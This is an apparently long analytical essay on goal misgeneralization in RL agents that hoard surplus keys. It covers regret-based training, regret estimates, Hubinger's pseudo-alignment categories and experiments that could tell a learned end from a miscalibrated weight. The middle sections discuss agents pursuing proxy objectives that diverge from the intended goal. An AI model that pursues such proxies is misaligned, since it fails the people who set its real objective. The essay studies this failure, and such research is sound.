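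The second theorem guarantees that if a policy comes within some tolerance of the smallest achievable worst-case regret, it also comes within that tolerance of the best return on any mixture of levels from the game. Because the agent can see the whole level, a single policy could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.02 of that has a regret of at most 0.02 in each level, and so in any mixture of them.

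This guarantee limits lost reward but doesn't forbid the habit. An agent that fetches spare keys still meets the guarantee if the detours lose less reward than the tolerance allows. In the rebuilt game they can easily lose more, because episodes are short and the agent can open at most three chests, so missing one loses a third of the possible total.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents to maximise the worst-case return, which leaves out the comparison with a perfect player. These agents did badly even in ordinary levels. The lowest returns come from levels that nobody can solve. For most of the mixtures tested in a related maze with a single piece of cheese, the program choosing the levels filled about 80 per cent of its store with mazes where walls cut off the cheese. Regret avoids this problem because it is zero in a level where even a perfect agent earns nothing.

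### How many key-rich levels ordinary training needs

For ordinary training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated new random levels for each update. They varied the share of key-rich levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained agents on no key-rich levels and on only key-rich levels. Each agent in the keys game trained for 400 million steps.

The agents kept misgeneralizing until about 10 per cent of the levels were key-rich. Under the settings that Abdel Sadek and colleagues list, 400 million steps amount to about 3.1 million levels. When 1 per cent of these were key-rich, an agent met about 31,000 key-rich levels and still did poorly in them. But it had little incentive to improve, because missing one chest of three in every key-rich level would reduce its total reward by only about 0.3 per cent. If 10 per cent of levels were key-rich, it would lose about 3 per cent.

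Other games needed a smaller share of distinguishing levels. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues prevented the failure with 2 per cent, the smallest positive share they tried. About 1 per cent was enough in a maze where a dish lay with the cheese in ordinary levels and apart from it in distinguishing ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed the dish in six identical layers of the input, and the cheese in one, to make the dish prominent. When they showed the dish in a single layer, ordinary training was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. The 10 per cent figure therefore applies to one game, and the share that training needs depends partly on how easily the network picks up the proxy.

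Longer training helped somewhat. When distinguishing levels made up 0.1 per cent of training levels, agents in the dish maze gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps weren't enough to match most of the regret-based methods.

In key-rich levels, agents carried more keys on average where they earned less reward. This is consistent with the agents overvaluing keys, but the two measures aren't independent. Opening a chest uses up a key, so an agent that can't find the chests for any reason will also carry more keys.

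A general lack of skill probably doesn't explain this, because the same agents did well in ordinary levels, where they had to cross the maze for three scattered keys. But chests had been common in their training, so they may have had little practice crossing a maze to reach one. Counting how often an agent passed up a nearby chest for a more distant surplus key would show whether it had too much interest in keys or too little in chests.

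### Searching for the levels where the agent falls short

Regret-based training uses a second program, the adversary, to choose levels for the agent. The most advanced adversary that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested is ACCEL, which keeps a store of 4,096 levels and repeats these steps:

1. It generates new random levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest regret.
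2. It trains the agent on levels from the store and updates their estimates.
3. It makes 12 small random edits to each of those levels, such as moving a wall or a key, and stores the edited versions if the agent's regret in them is high.

In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never changed the number of keys or chests, so they couldn't make an ordinary level key-rich, but they could turn one key-rich level into many similar ones. Even when only 1 in 100,000 random levels is key-rich, ACCEL can fill much of its store with variations on a key-rich level if the agent does badly in it.

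With exact regret, ACCEL was robust at every positive share tested. A simpler adversary that could store and replay levels but not edit them was less robust, because it could get each key-rich level only by chance.

When edits could change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even if the random generator produced no key-rich levels. But in the keys game, these edits were equally likely to produce either of the two kinds of level, so the designers had still supplied key-rich levels through the edits.

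The search also takes more computing time. A run in the keys game took about 110 minutes with a regret-based method and 60 minutes with ordinary training, although the agents learned from the same number of steps.

### When nobody knows the best possible return

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return for each level. In the keys game, a program can find it by trying every sensible order of collection, but most real tasks are far too large for this. The game has 720 ways to choose three of ten keys in order, 6 orders for the three chests, and 5 ways to interleave them so that a key always comes before the chest it opens, which makes 21,600 sequences.

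Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also tested an estimate that needs no such calculation. It is the highest return any run has achieved in the level minus the agent's latest average. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys game.

They attribute the problem to the scarcity of chests in key-rich levels, where an agent rarely does well by chance. Suppose an agent always opens exactly one chest in a key-rich level. Its best return equals its average, so the estimated regret is zero, although a perfect agent would open two more chests. In an ordinary level, the same agent might average 2.5 chests and have once opened all three, for an estimated regret of 0.5. The adversary then prefers the ordinary level, where the agent has little to learn, and ACCEL's edits compound the mistake. The estimate works only if the agent sometimes does the right thing by accident,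 which is rare for an agent with a consistent bad habit.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in a maze with a key and a locked door. In most of the paper's random levels the agent can ignore the key, but in a few the door blocks the only way to the goal. These are the levels where the agent is least likely to succeed.

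Their alternative detects drops in the critic's predicted total return. If the critic predicts 0.4 at the start, 0.9 after the agent picks up the key, and much less a few steps later, the agent has probably missed an opportunity for reward. When the critic is accurate and the game has no chance events, the best possible return is at least 0.9 (ignoring discounting), so the regret is at least 0.5 even if no run has ever succeeded. Mead and colleagues found that training on this estimate consistently improved on training on the older ones.

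Choosing training levels by estimated regret might also work well for surplus keys. A critic that had learned to count one chest for every key would expect ten chests in a level with ten keys but only three chests. The agent would fall far short of that prediction, so the level would appear to have high regret. It would then be more likely to be chosen for training, which would help correct the critic's overvaluation of keys.

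### What the remedy takes for granted

Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't assume that anyone knows the proxy goal in advance, but they do assume that training can include distinguishing levels once they have been identified, and that the reward in those levels is correct. Both assumptions are easy to meet in the keys game, where a designer can create such levels by changing two numbers, and opening a chest earns 1 in any level. They are harder to meet in tasks where the unusual situations can't be simulated, or where the designers never considered what the reward should be there. If the reward is wrong in those situations, the regret will be wrong too, and the search will concentrate training on those errors.

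The agent must also see enough of the level to play it perfectly. Otherwise, even the best policy may have some regret. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) argue in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that an adversary can then get stuck on levels where the agent can't improve. The rebuilt keys game avoids this by showing the agent the whole level.

Testing whether more varied training also helps with shields and trees would require separate mixtures of levels for each. *jaxgmg*, an unfinished code library for studying goal misgeneralization, includes the keys game and Monster World, and its plans mention a "forest recovery" environment. So far, its built-in training program runs only in the maze with cheese in the corner.

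### What an easy cure shows

The results make it very likely that the levels missing from training caused the surplus-key habit. The same kind of network, trained in the same way, learned to handle surplus keys once its training included enough of them. The shield agent similarly learned to switch to apples when trained on longer episodes of 100 steps. It is much less clear what changed inside the agents.

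More varied training may have corrected a weight. In the crude critic aN + bS, where N is the number of keys and S the number of surplus keys, ordinary training leaves b near 0. In a level with ten keys and three chests, that critic predicts a reward of ten but the actual reward is three, so training starts to move b towards −1. The critic values keys only as a means to chests both before and after this correction.

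In the simpler model, ordinary levels would not push b back towards 0, so even rare key-rich levels should eventually correct it. But the trained agents still did poorly after about 31,000 key-rich levels. A likely reason is that training a network on ordinary levels also disturbs the adjustments made on key-rich ones.

The other possibility is that key-rich levels replaced one goal with another. An agent that pursued keys for their own sake would also lose reward in those levels, and training would also weaken whatever made it pursue them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a proxy goal in which a weight, η, separates the wrong goal from the right one. Raising η to 1 turns an agent that collects keys and chests into one that values only chests. A graph of reward against the share of key-rich levels would look the same under either explanation.

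How quickly more varied training corrects the behaviour also doesn't show whether the cause was a wrong goal or a badly set weight. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, we would expect a wrong goal to be corrected quickly, but a badly set weight should also be quick to correct. Very slow correction would suggest a missing skill, but it wouldn't favour either of the other two explanations.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained every agent from scratch, so they showed how to prevent the habit, not how to remove it. Brown and Young provide some evidence on removal. They trained agents to reach one kind of object and then another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for colours and shapes that the second goal didn't have. In the simple model they fitted to these preferences, each stage changes the weights only as far as the new goal requires. An agent that had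 learned to take every key might therefore keep the habit through much further training, unless that training included surplus keys. This persistence fits the idea of adjustable weights, but Brown and Young describe the same weights as the agent's values, so their model doesn't separate the two explanations.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, tracked how an agent's behaviour changed during training in a simplified version of the maze with cheese in the corner. The cheese was in the top-left corner in some episodes and in a random place in the rest. In a typical run with random placement in 60 per cent of episodes, the agent at first moved up or left with equal probability wherever the cheese was. Later in training it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way, and only after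 that did it go straight to the cheese. The policy stayed almost the same for long periods and changed quickly in between.

Elliott and colleagues argue that training can move an agent to a fundamentally different policy, as well as refine and add to its earlier one, as is usually assumed. As evidence, they estimated the complexity of each policy from how sensitive its performance was to small changes in the network's internal numbers. The average estimate rose from about 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third, so the policies differed in complexity as well as in behaviour.

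A sudden change doesn't necessarily mean the agent swapped one goal for another. In Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, a tiny increase in β switched the best policy from moving on to staying put. The corner-seeking agent also had more to learn than an agent that hoards keys. It ignored the cheese at first, whereas the key-hoarding agent already responds to both keys and chests and may only need to compare how many of each are left.

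One result from the rebuilt keys game slightly supports the explanation that agents give keys the wrong weight, rather than that they learn the wrong goal. The agents that trained only on key-rich levels did well there but poorly in ordinary levels, where keys were scarce. They had no obvious reason to learn a wrong goal, since chests were scarce in their training and only opening them earned reward. They had probably never needed to go far for a key, so they undervalued keys when keys became hard to find. If an agent can undervalue a means while pursuing the right goal, it could presumably overvalue one too.

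## Whether a means became an end or a rule of thumb was miscalibrated

An agent that takes eight keys when there are only four chests could be doing at least four different things:

- It may want keys for themselves. Having one more key is then one of its goals, whether or not the key opens anything.
- It may give keys a fixed weight. The network in effect scores each possible move, and a key in that direction adds the same amount however many keys the agent already holds.
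- It may follow a simple rule of action, such as "go to the nearest key, and look for a chest only when no keys are left".
- It may want to open chests but misjudge how much another key will help.

All four explain why the agent does well where chests are plentiful and takes too many keys where they aren't, but they make different predictions about other mazes. In one such maze, the agent holds one key and stands in a corridor with a chest two steps one way and a spare key six steps the other way. In another, there are keys but no chests. In a third, one key lies four steps to the west and a row of five keys begins five steps to the east.

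| Explanation | Chest at 2 steps, key at 6 | Keys but no chests | One key to the west, five to the east |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants keys for themselves | Key, unless it wants chests too | Collects the keys | East |
| Fixed weight | Chest, unless keys weigh over three times as much | Collects the keys | East if the pulls of several keys add up |
| Nearest key first | Key | Collects the keys | West |
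| Wants chests, misjudges keys | Chest | Leaves the keys | Depends on where the chests are |

The "three times" figure assumes that the agent divides each target's weight by its distance. A chest of weight 1 then scores 1/2 and a key of weight w scores w/6, so the key scores higher only if w is more than 3.

In the third maze, an agent that starts with the row reaches the six keys after an average of 9.5 steps, compared with 13.2 for one that starts with the single key. An agent that valued keys and preferred to get them sooner would go east to the row, but the nearest-key rule sends it west to the single key.

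An agent that misjudges how useful keys are would leave them alone in a maze without chests only if its misjudgment were moderate. If it expected every key to open a chest even with no chest in sight, it would collect them all, and this "belief" would be hard to tell from a fixed weight on keys.

### Where these explanations fit among kinds of pseudo-alignment

Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the training objective on past data but not on all the data it might receive later. They describe three ways this can happen: proxy alignment, approximate alignment and suboptimality alignment.

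In proxy alignment, the agent optimises a stand-in for the real objective. One form is side-effect alignment, where pursuing the stand-in happens to produce what the designers want. For example, a robot that tries to sweep as many dusty floors as possible keeps the house clean until it gets the chance to scatter the dust and sweep again. Another form is instrumental alignment, where the agent does what the designers want because that advances the stand-in. A robot that tries to collect dust in its bag will clean floors because that is the easiest way to get dust, until it finds the soil in a potted plant.

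In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, an agent that wants keys for their own sake would be side-effect aligned, since it opens chests in the course of chasing keys. The term is easy to confuse with Langosco and colleagues' label for the same experiment, "instrumental goals", which means that keys are a means to the reward. An instrumentally aligned agent in Hubinger and colleagues' sense would open chests in order to get keys, as it might if the chests had keys inside.

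Approximate alignment means that the network's objective matches the real one except for errors that come from having to represent it inside the network. The error in "open chests, with a little extra for keys" probably has a different cause, because similar networks learned to handle surplus keys once their training included enough of them.

In suboptimality alignment, an agent has the wrong objective but behaves well because of its mistakes. For example, a robot that wants to reduce the amount of stuff in existence might clean because it wrongly thinks that sweeping up dirt destroys it. An agent that wants chests but overestimates the value of keys is nearly the opposite, because it has the right objective and makes mistakes. Hubinger and colleagues explicitly exclude such agents, so by their definitions it isn't pseudo-aligned.

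The scheme applies only to networks that search among options for the one that best serves an objective, so it also excludes a fixed weight or a nearest-key rule. It therefore covers only the explanation that keys are an end, and only if the network searches.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest why training might produce such an end. They see proxy alignment as a kind of pre-computation, in which training identifies useful things so that the agent can pursue them without working out why they are useful. This is worthwhile when the link between the proxy and the real objective is stable, as the link between keys and chests was in every training level. But training could store the same result as a weight or a rule, without any search or objective.

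Before anyone had trained the agent, readers of Barnett's proposal disagreed about whether inner search matters. One doubted that hoarding keys would be evidence of mesa-optimisation, but wanted the experiment done anyway so that there would be a concrete agent to disagree about. Another didn't see why mesa-optimisation in particular should matter, because they thought the risk comes from goal misgeneralisation whether or not the agent searches. The first reader replied that the experiment would still be a good demonstration of goal misgeneralisation, and that they had meant only that such a failure isn't automatically an example of mesa-optimisation.

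They were both right, but about different questions. Whether the agent searches doesn't affect how much reward it loses in the test levels, since a chest it ignores stays closed either way. But it matters for predicting what the agent would do in a new kind of maze. An agent that searches for ways to get keys might find one it never used in training, whereas an agent acting on a weight or a rule would more likely repeat familiar movements, whether or not they still led to keys.

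### The argument that keys became an end

The case for saying that the agent wants keys for themselves can be put in three premises:

1. The agent never received a reward for picking up a key.
2. It competently goes out of its way for keys that open nothing.
3. Whatever an agent competently pursues when it serves nothing further, the agent pursues for its own sake.

If all three are true, the agent pursues surplus keys for their own sake, and this can't be explained by the designers having rewarded it for doing so.

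The claim about reward is true, but it supports the argument less than it seems to. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a forum post, argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, rather than telling an agent what to value. Rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish would then strengthen its routines for recognising rubbish, seeking it and putting it away. If this is right, the reward for opening chests would strengthen routines for recognising and seeking keys, because those came before the reward. The agent would end up with a key-seeking routine whether or not it wanted keys, and even a direct reward for keys wouldn't have shown that it wanted them.

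The claim about competent detours also seems true, although nobody has reported how often the agent makes them. It finds its way to keys through mazes it has never seen. Its attempts to reach the pictures in its inventory are an exception.

Competent pursuit of something useless need not be pursuit for its own sake, and the argument is weak where it claims otherwise. A robot vacuum cleaner that runs every morning will clean a floor that somebody has just cleaned, steering around the furniture and covering every corner. Few people would conclude that it values sweeping as an end. It runs a routine that is usually useful, without checking whether the routine is useful today.

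The phrase "serves nothing further" can mean that the key is in fact useless or that it is useless as far as the agent can tell. On the first meaning, the premise is false, because an agent might fetch a useless key out of habit or because it mistakenly expects the key to open a chest. On the second, the premise is much more plausible, since an agent that registers a key as useless and still goes for it does seem to want the key. But then the evidence has to show that this agent registered the surplus keys as useless, and its training had given it no reason to compare keys with chests. The argument works only if the phrase has the first meaning in the description of the agent and the second in the step to the conclusion.

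*Discovering Agents* (2022), a paper on recognising agents in causal models, tries to define "for its own sake" exactly. Roughly, something is terminal for a system if the system adapts its behaviour to changes in how that thing comes about, even after everything the thing leads to has been cut away. The adaptation must also vanish once the system's behaviour no longer has any effects, which shows that it was for the sake of those effects. To test this with keys, an experimenter would make them open nothing and see whether the agent still adapted to changes in how to get them.

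It isn't clear what "adapt" means for a network whose training is over. If it includes further training with the same reward, the agent should gradually stop pursuing useless keys, which would make them merely instrumental. But that result describes the network together with its training, and the question was about the network alone. If adapting excludes further training, the network may hardly adapt at all. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* makes a related criticism. The method depends on which variables someone counts as "mechanisms" but doesn't define the term, so whether a causal model contains an agent may depend on how the model is drawn.

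The language in two of the papers on the keys game seems to support the argument. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that in their version keys have instrumental but no intrinsic value, and that their proxy goal rewards collecting keys "for its own sake". But that proxy goal is a reward function they wrote to sort levels into two kinds, not a goal they found inside an agent.

Langosco and colleagues say that the agent "learns an objective (collecting keys)" that is only instrumentally useful for opening chests. Elsewhere they are more careful. They call gathering keys a hypothesis about the agent's behavioural objective, allow that other objectives might explain its behaviour, and say that for their purposes it is enough to show that some plausible proxy exists. They tested a rival hypothesis only for CoinRun, where they asked whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall at the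 end of the level.

### Mill's miser

John Stuart Mill describes how a means can become an end in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861). Money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, and people want it for what it will buy. Many come to want it "in and for itself". Mill's evidence is that the desire to have money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and keeps growing as the desires for things it could buy fade.

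The keys agent gathers more than it can use, as a miser does, but it doesn't show the signs that Mill relies on. It gives up a key whenever it walks onto a chest, and no one has reported that it avoids chests to keep its keys. There is also no sign that keys came to attract it more as chests attracted it less. Apart from the trouble with its inventory, it seems to treat the last key in the maze much as it treated keys in training.

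Later in the same chapter, Mill distinguishes desire from will, which habit can control. People keep doing many things out of habit that they first did for a reason, sometimes even against their deliberate preference. Collecting surplus keys is more like such a habit than like the miser's desire for money. The agent had a reason to fetch keys in training, in the sense that fetching them led to reward, and it kept fetching them after that reason was gone.

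### The argument for a rule of thumb

The evidence for a miscalibrated rule of thumb is the keys agent's design, the shield agent's partial switch, and the fact that the keys agent still opens chests.

The keys agent had no memory, so it couldn't decide to gather every key and then stick to that decision. It had to choose again at each step to move towards a key, which sounds more like a reflex than a purpose.

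But a maze looks almost the same from one step to the next, so a network without memory can reach the same plan each time. Still, Hubinger and colleagues expect memory to make learned search more likely, because a network can then save intermediate results and spread a long computation over many steps. The lack of memory is therefore some evidence against learned search. It is only weak evidence about whether the network treats keys as an end, and it doesn't apply to the shield and tree agents, which apparently had memory.

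Better evidence comes from another agent that Langosco and colleagues trained, using the same network design as the keys agent. It learned to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the network's internals. They also collected about 5,000 mazes in which the agent at some point had to choose between the cheese and the corner. A simple statistical model using only three distances predicted the choice correctly in 82.4 per cent of mazes. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4 per cent.

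One of those distances was the straight-line distance from the agent to the cheese, which helped to predict the choice even after accounting for the number of steps to it. An agent that had cheese as its goal and planned a route to it should respond only to the number of steps, since cheese behind a wall may be two cells away in a straight line but thirty steps away by the shortest route. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing nearby cheese activates the pursuit of it. This looks more like a cue setting off a habit than a plan to reach a goal.

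Mini and colleagues also found evidence that the agent doesn't act purely by reflex. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers, tracked where the cheese was. Replacing these channels with ones recorded when the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move in 40 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both recordings. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers there to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, though this didn't work for every location. They describe the network as having goal representations that someone can redirect.

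A small network without memory may still contain something like a goal. The keys agent may well have channels that track keys. But finding them wouldn't show that the agent valued keys as an end, because it would also need to track keys if it followed a nearest-key rule or valued them only for opening chests.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues makes it harder to say that the keys agent wants chests and misjudges keys. The natural place to look for such a misjudgment is the critic, which estimates the value of each state. In CoinRun, they made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall, but the actor, which chooses the moves, walked through it all 114 times. They describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". If the keys agent's critic overvalued keys, that would help explain how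 training shaped the actor, but the actor might take surplus keys for a different reason.

The shield agent's partial switch to apples shows that it doesn't put shields above everything else, but doesn't establish that it was following a heuristic. An agent that wanted both apples and shields as ends could trade one off against the other, and would also collect a mixture.

The opened chests are limited as evidence in the same way. They rule out an agent that wants only to hold keys, but not one that wants both keys and chests, or one that wants to pick up keys and doesn't care what happens to them afterwards.

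Arghal and colleagues tested a language-model agent that had to reach a goal square by one of two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same grid without a key. In their other gridworld, it took the useless key in only 17 per cent of runs. The agent behaved as if it gave the key a small weight, which often decided between equal routes but was often outweighed elsewhere. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to establish an agent's goals, partly because a lack of ability can look like the lack of a goal.

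### Is there any difference between an end and a weight?

A sceptic could reply that this dispute is only about words. If a key adds the same amount to a move's score whether or not there is a chest to open, the agent treats keys as valuable regardless of their use. In such a simple agent, having keys as a terminal goal may amount to nothing more than that.

Dennett's intentional stance seems to support the sceptic, since using it means judging goals by how well they predict behaviour. Shah and colleagues base their definition on it, so they can say that an agent's behaviour is consistent with collecting shields without saying why or claiming that the agent has inner desires. That is reasonable for a definition that has to cover many kinds of learning system, but it means their examples can't be used as evidence that agents come to want things for their own sake.

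The question remains under Dennett's intentional stance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* sums up Dennett's agents as systems "moved by reasons", and a reason usually combines a desire with a belief. An observer can describe the keys agent as wanting keys, or as wanting chests and believing that there are never enough keys. Both descriptions predict the detours in the test levels, and under the stance, the better description is the one that predicts behavior better over a wider range of mazes.

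Without such a restriction, ascribing goals becomes too easy. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) points out that if any utility function is allowed, anything in a causal model whose behaviour can vary counts as an agent. A constant utility function is enough, because it makes all actions equally good, so whatever the system does is optimal.

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization narrows the possible explanations by comparing two kinds. One is that the system is an agent pursuing some reward, and the other is that it is a "device", a fixed table listing what to do for each observation. The definition favours whichever gives the observed path a higher probability. They tested this on computer-generated paths through a 20 by 20 gridworld. A path that led competently to the wrong place had an over 99.9 per cent probability of coming from an agent,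 compared with about 7 per cent for one that wandered at random most of the time.

This test separates competent from aimless behaviour, but it wouldn't distinguish an agent that wants keys from one that follows a nearest-key rule. Its devices could see only the type of cell directly in front of them, so none could head for a distant key. The test would therefore classify a nearest-key rule as an agent. If devices could see the whole maze, a device's table could contain the keys agent's entire policy, and the result would depend on how plausible such a large table seemed beforehand.

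Langosco and colleagues draw on a more useful distinction from Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh. Sometimes no experiment can tell two reward functions apart, because one is a rescaled version of the other. In other cases, the two call for the same behaviour in every situation observed so far but would call for different behaviour in a new one. The sceptic assumes that no experiment could tell an end from a weight, which is true of some weights. If keys attracted the agent equally in every possible maze, whatever route it had to take to them, it would be pointless to insist that it didn't really want them.

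But a weight can be attached to the outcome of having another key or to the sight of a key nearby. Suppose one key is two cells away behind a wall and takes 20 steps to reach, and another is six cells away along an open corridor. An agent with a weight on the outcome goes down the corridor, while one with a weight on the sight may be drawn towards the wall, as the cheese agent was to some extent. An agent with a weight on the outcome should also take an unfamiliar route to a key if that is the only one, and should stop pursuing a picture of a key once it can tell that it is only a picture.

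Some researchers would accept these differences and still call the weight a value. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, summarises a theory by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. They suggest that human values are influences on decisions, which they call "shards", that reinforcement builds up and particular contexts activate. On this view, the keys agent has a key shard that activates when it sees a key, and it is a mistake to ask whether this shard is a habit or a value, because values are made of such habits.

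In the forum discussion *shard theory is it true for humans*, one participant accepts the theory for very basic reinforcement learning systems but wonders whether larger systems that run for longer might develop higher-level goals. That division seems sensible. The theory describes the cheese agent well and explains how a learned attraction can depend on what the agent sees. But it supports the claim that a means became an end only if we change what that claim means. Saying that an agent has a "key shard" doesn't imply that it would look for new ways to get keys, and that behavior is much of what people fear when they hear that a means has become an end.

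### Keys, shields and trees

A miscalibrated rule of thumb is the best explanation for the keys agent, though the evidence is thin. It requires only what training is known to have provided, which was constant practice at fetching keys and none at leaving them. It also fits the agents in the rebuilt game that were trained only where keys were plentiful and then undervalued them. It is unknown whether the rule gives keys extra weight or always puts them first, because nobody has measured what the agent does with the remaining chests once it has every key. The agent might value keys as an end, but no observation so far requires that explanation. A literal misjudgment about keys by an agent whose goal is chests is harder to believe, because the network would have to represent chests as the purpose of fetching keys.

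The shield agent probably had a weight that training had only partly adjusted. Once the monsters were gone, it took fewer shields than an agent that always preferred them would have, so the attraction seems to have depended somewhat on the monsters. If the agent had wanted shields for their own sake, the attraction should not have weakened then. This isn't conclusive, since the limit of ten shields or a mixture of different networks could produce the same averages. The agent might also have wanted only apples and safety and collected shields in case more monsters came, although the game never adds monsters during an episode and the agent had at least 120 million episodes to learn that.

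The argument that a means became an end is very weak in the case of the trees. The only means that could have become an end is fast felling, and even speed is slightly rewarded in itself, because discounting makes earlier rewards worth more. Ignorance of how trees grow back would also explain the collapse, so a mistaken belief is a much more serious possibility here than with keys or shields.

Nothing in the published results suggests that the tree agent searched for ways to achieve an objective. If it did, and its objective was speed, it would be the closest match in the three experiments to suboptimality alignment. Its clumsiness would have made it seem to harvest sustainably until it became skilled enough to empty the board.

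## Experiments that could separate the explanations

To see what the trained agent had learned, Barnett proposed comparing it with two hand-coded agents, one that plays perfectly for keys and one that plays perfectly for chests. Barnett thought that a closer resemblance to the key agent would be good evidence of a wrong objective. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues have built about half of what it needs.

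### Barnett's two hand-coded agents

To estimate regret, their program already tries every sensible order of collection in each level of the rebuilt keys game. An order in which the mouse opens its three chests at steps s₁, s₂ and s₃ scores

γ^(s₁ − 1) + γ^(s₂ − 1) + γ^(s₃ − 1)

and the highest score is the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use only that number, but the winning order is also the route of a perfect chest player. A perfect key player should be no harder to write. If we ignore the time limit, the best way to continue depends only on where the player stands and which keys are left, which makes about 5,000 cases for ten keys.

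The simplest measure of resemblance is the share of steps on which the trained agent makes the same move as a hand-coded one. This can mislead because the two hand-coded agents often make the same move, so only the steps on which they differ should count. Suppose all three agents make the same move on 70 steps out of 100, and on the other 30 the trained agent matches the key player 24 times and the chest player 6 times. Its overall agreement is 94 per cent with the key player and 76 per cent with the chest player, which looks like a modest difference, but on the steps where those two differ it matches the key player 80 per cent of the time.

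A strong resemblance to the key player would settle little, because an agent that wants keys, one that gives them a fixed weight and one that always goes to the nearest key would all resemble it. Only an agent that wants chests but misjudges keys might resemble the chest player more, and only if it misjudged them mildly.

More hand-coded agents would help separate the explanations. A perfect key player plans ahead, so it may pass up a single nearby key for a cluster further away, which an agent that always goes to the nearest key would never do. Running an agent written to collect every key and then open every chest would answer Shimi's question about what happens once the maze has no keys left.

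### Changing what a key is worth

The other tests in this part are proposals too. Each changes how useful a key is, or how much the agent must give up to get it, and checks whether the agent responds.

The easiest experiment is to add surplus keys one at a time. Langosco and colleagues tested one ratio of keys to chests, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested ten keys with three chests, so nobody knows how the behaviour changes in between. The rebuilt game allows up to ten of each. With four chests and two to ten keys, an agent that values keys correctly stops at four, and one that overrates them somewhat might stop at six. Under the other explanations, a graph of keys taken against keys available should have no bend at four.

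Varying the distances to a key and a chest can test whether the key's weight is fixed. The agent holds a key to a chest two steps away, and the experimenter moves a second key further off until the agent prefers the chest. If the agent divides fixed weights by distance and switches when the second key is six steps away, it should switch at twelve steps when the chest is four steps away, whether it holds one key or five. If it switches at a shorter distance when it holds more keys, the key's weight isn't fixed.

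Walling off all the chests looks like a more direct test, since no key can then open anything. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a similar method from animal psychology. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food less desirable, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill. The rat should stop pressing if it was doing so for the sake of the food, but carry on if it was pressing out of habit. In experiments, rats tended to stop after moderate training and to carry on after extensive training.

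Walling off the chests creates two problems. The agent may not notice that the chests are out of reach, so the experimenter should first check that it prefers an open chest to a walled-off one. Agents trained in the rebuilt game have at least met this situation, because its random walls sometimes cut off a chest. The more serious problem is that an agent that cares only about chests might still pick up keys out of indifference, since nothing it does can earn a reward when no chest is reachable.

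A closer copy of the rat experiment would make chests harmful. After ordinary training, the experimenter starts the agent beside a chest, holding the only key in the maze, and takes away a point whenever it opens the chest. Once the agent has learned to avoid chests, it goes back into a maze with keys. If it used to collect them in order to open chests, it should now leave keys alone. A second agent should get the same extra training with the reward unchanged, because any further training might disturb how the network handles keys. The first agent would probably still collect keys, since the extra training never includes a key lying in the maze. That would count against the explanation that it wants chests, but it wouldn't distinguish among the other three.

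Penalizing the agent for collecting keys might separate the explanations. Delay is a poor penalty here because the discounting was so mild, and a penalty the agent has never encountered can't influence it. One option is to train a new agent in mazes where keys are still scarce and some cells subtract part of a point, then place surplus keys behind such cells.

| Explanation | Surplus raised one key at a time | Chests made harmful | Surplus key behind a costly cell |
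| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants keys for themselves | Takes them all | Still takes keys | Pays up to some price |
| Fixed weight | Takes them all, unless a chest is much nearer | Still takes keys | Pays up to some price |
| Nearest key first | Takes them all | Still takes keys | Pays any price |
| Wants chests, misjudges keys | Stops, but too late | Leaves keys | Pays less as its keys pile up |

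The first two rows are almost the same. Only keys behind walls might separate them, and only if the weight is on seeing a key.

Testing how far a correction generalizes might be more informative than measuring how little retraining removes the habit, because a quick correction is equally consistent with a wrong goal and a wrong weight. An experimenter could retrain the agent on levels with six keys and four chests until it leaves two keys behind, then test it with ten keys and two chests. If it leaves eight keys, it has probably learned to compare the number of keys with the number of chests. If it goes back to taking every key, it has only learned an exception for levels like the ones used in retraining.

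These experiments need many agents. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports training over 1,000 agents and running them for more than 10 million episodes. It traces the agents' preference to the colour channel each had learned to use to detect its goal, and concludes that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Even a careful experiment on one keys agent might therefore produce findings that don't apply to other agents.

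### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues compared agents, which pursue a goal, with devices, which only react to inputs. They took this comparison from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which introduced it. It doesn't require guessing the agent's goal beforehand.

Each kind covers many candidates, so the method averages over them. If τ is the path, R a possible goal and d a possible device, then

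p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R), summed over all goals R

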